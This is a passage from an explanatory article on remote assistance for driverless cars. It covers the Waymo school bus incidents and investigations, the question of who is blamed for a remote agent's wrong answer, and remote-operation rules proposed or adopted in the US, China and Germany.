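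The regulator is examining whether the fix was good enough. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. The regulator has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March.

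The NTSB is still working on the probable cause. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of driverless cars, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. He notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the preliminary facts came out, that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop running while buses were on the road, and that Waymo refused. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers about illegally passing school buses.

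Waymo's general safety record is much better than that. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). These figures cover the cars and the agents working together, so they can't show whether the agents' advice helps or harms. They also leave out illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody, such as the one in Austin, so a good crash record doesn't rule out bad handling of rare situations.

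Remote assistance is also little use when a car fails to detect that it needs help. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to drive round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Even if a car did request help with a closure, at 65 mph it would travel about 145 metres during a five-second exchange.

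### Who answers for an approved action?

If the car had hit a child, the agent in Michigan, the engineers and the managers would all have had some part in it. The agent gave a wrong answer, the engineers decided which questions the car would send and what it could do after a "no", and the managers decided to keep the cars operating during the school run.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame in such cases tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the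 operators' errors, although confusing displays or automation had helped cause them.

Remote agents fit her description well. They see a car for a few seconds and do not choose the question or the camera angle. Waymo still withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained, and May Mobility dismisses staff whose errors persist or are severe enough. Interiano describes a different approach at Aurora, which investigates how an error happened and may change the software tools or the procedure. This approach is more likely to uncover a badly worded question.

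One objection to Elish's argument is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's argument explains part of that outcome, since investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, but the driver was neglecting their only job. The argument applies only where the person had little control, and somebody has to establish that case by case.

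The Austin case also suggests that the operator doesn't always get the blame. The agent remains anonymous, while the recall, the federal query and most of the criticism name Waymo. The companies have made it harder to blame their staff by insisting that the software is the driver. Nuro, for example, calls its system the vehicle's only driver and operator. A company that tells a senator its agents only advise will have trouble arguing in court that an agent drove past the bus.

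### Rules proposed in 2026

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, how much delay is allowed, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. He also asked the road safety regulator to investigate. The reporting rules could reveal how often people intervene. The rules on location, delay and qualifications would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was in the country, presumably licensed and on one of Waymo's faster links.

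States and cities have taken different approaches. California already sets training requirements for remote staff. Texas has introduced licensing and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). In Washington, DC, a revised bill would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set a ratio of operators to cars and require a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A limit on hours or a ratio would protect operators from overload, but a rested operator can still misread an ambiguous prompt.

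*Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would require paid human safety monitors on board. A monitor in Austin could have looked out of the window at the bus, but a monitor may stop watching, as the driver in Tempe did.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, and have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of the 70 it had.

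Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car that can't continue by itself proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who must assess it before releasing the car to carry it out. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor's liability, so an injured person can claim compensation without the supervisor alone having to pay for the mistake.
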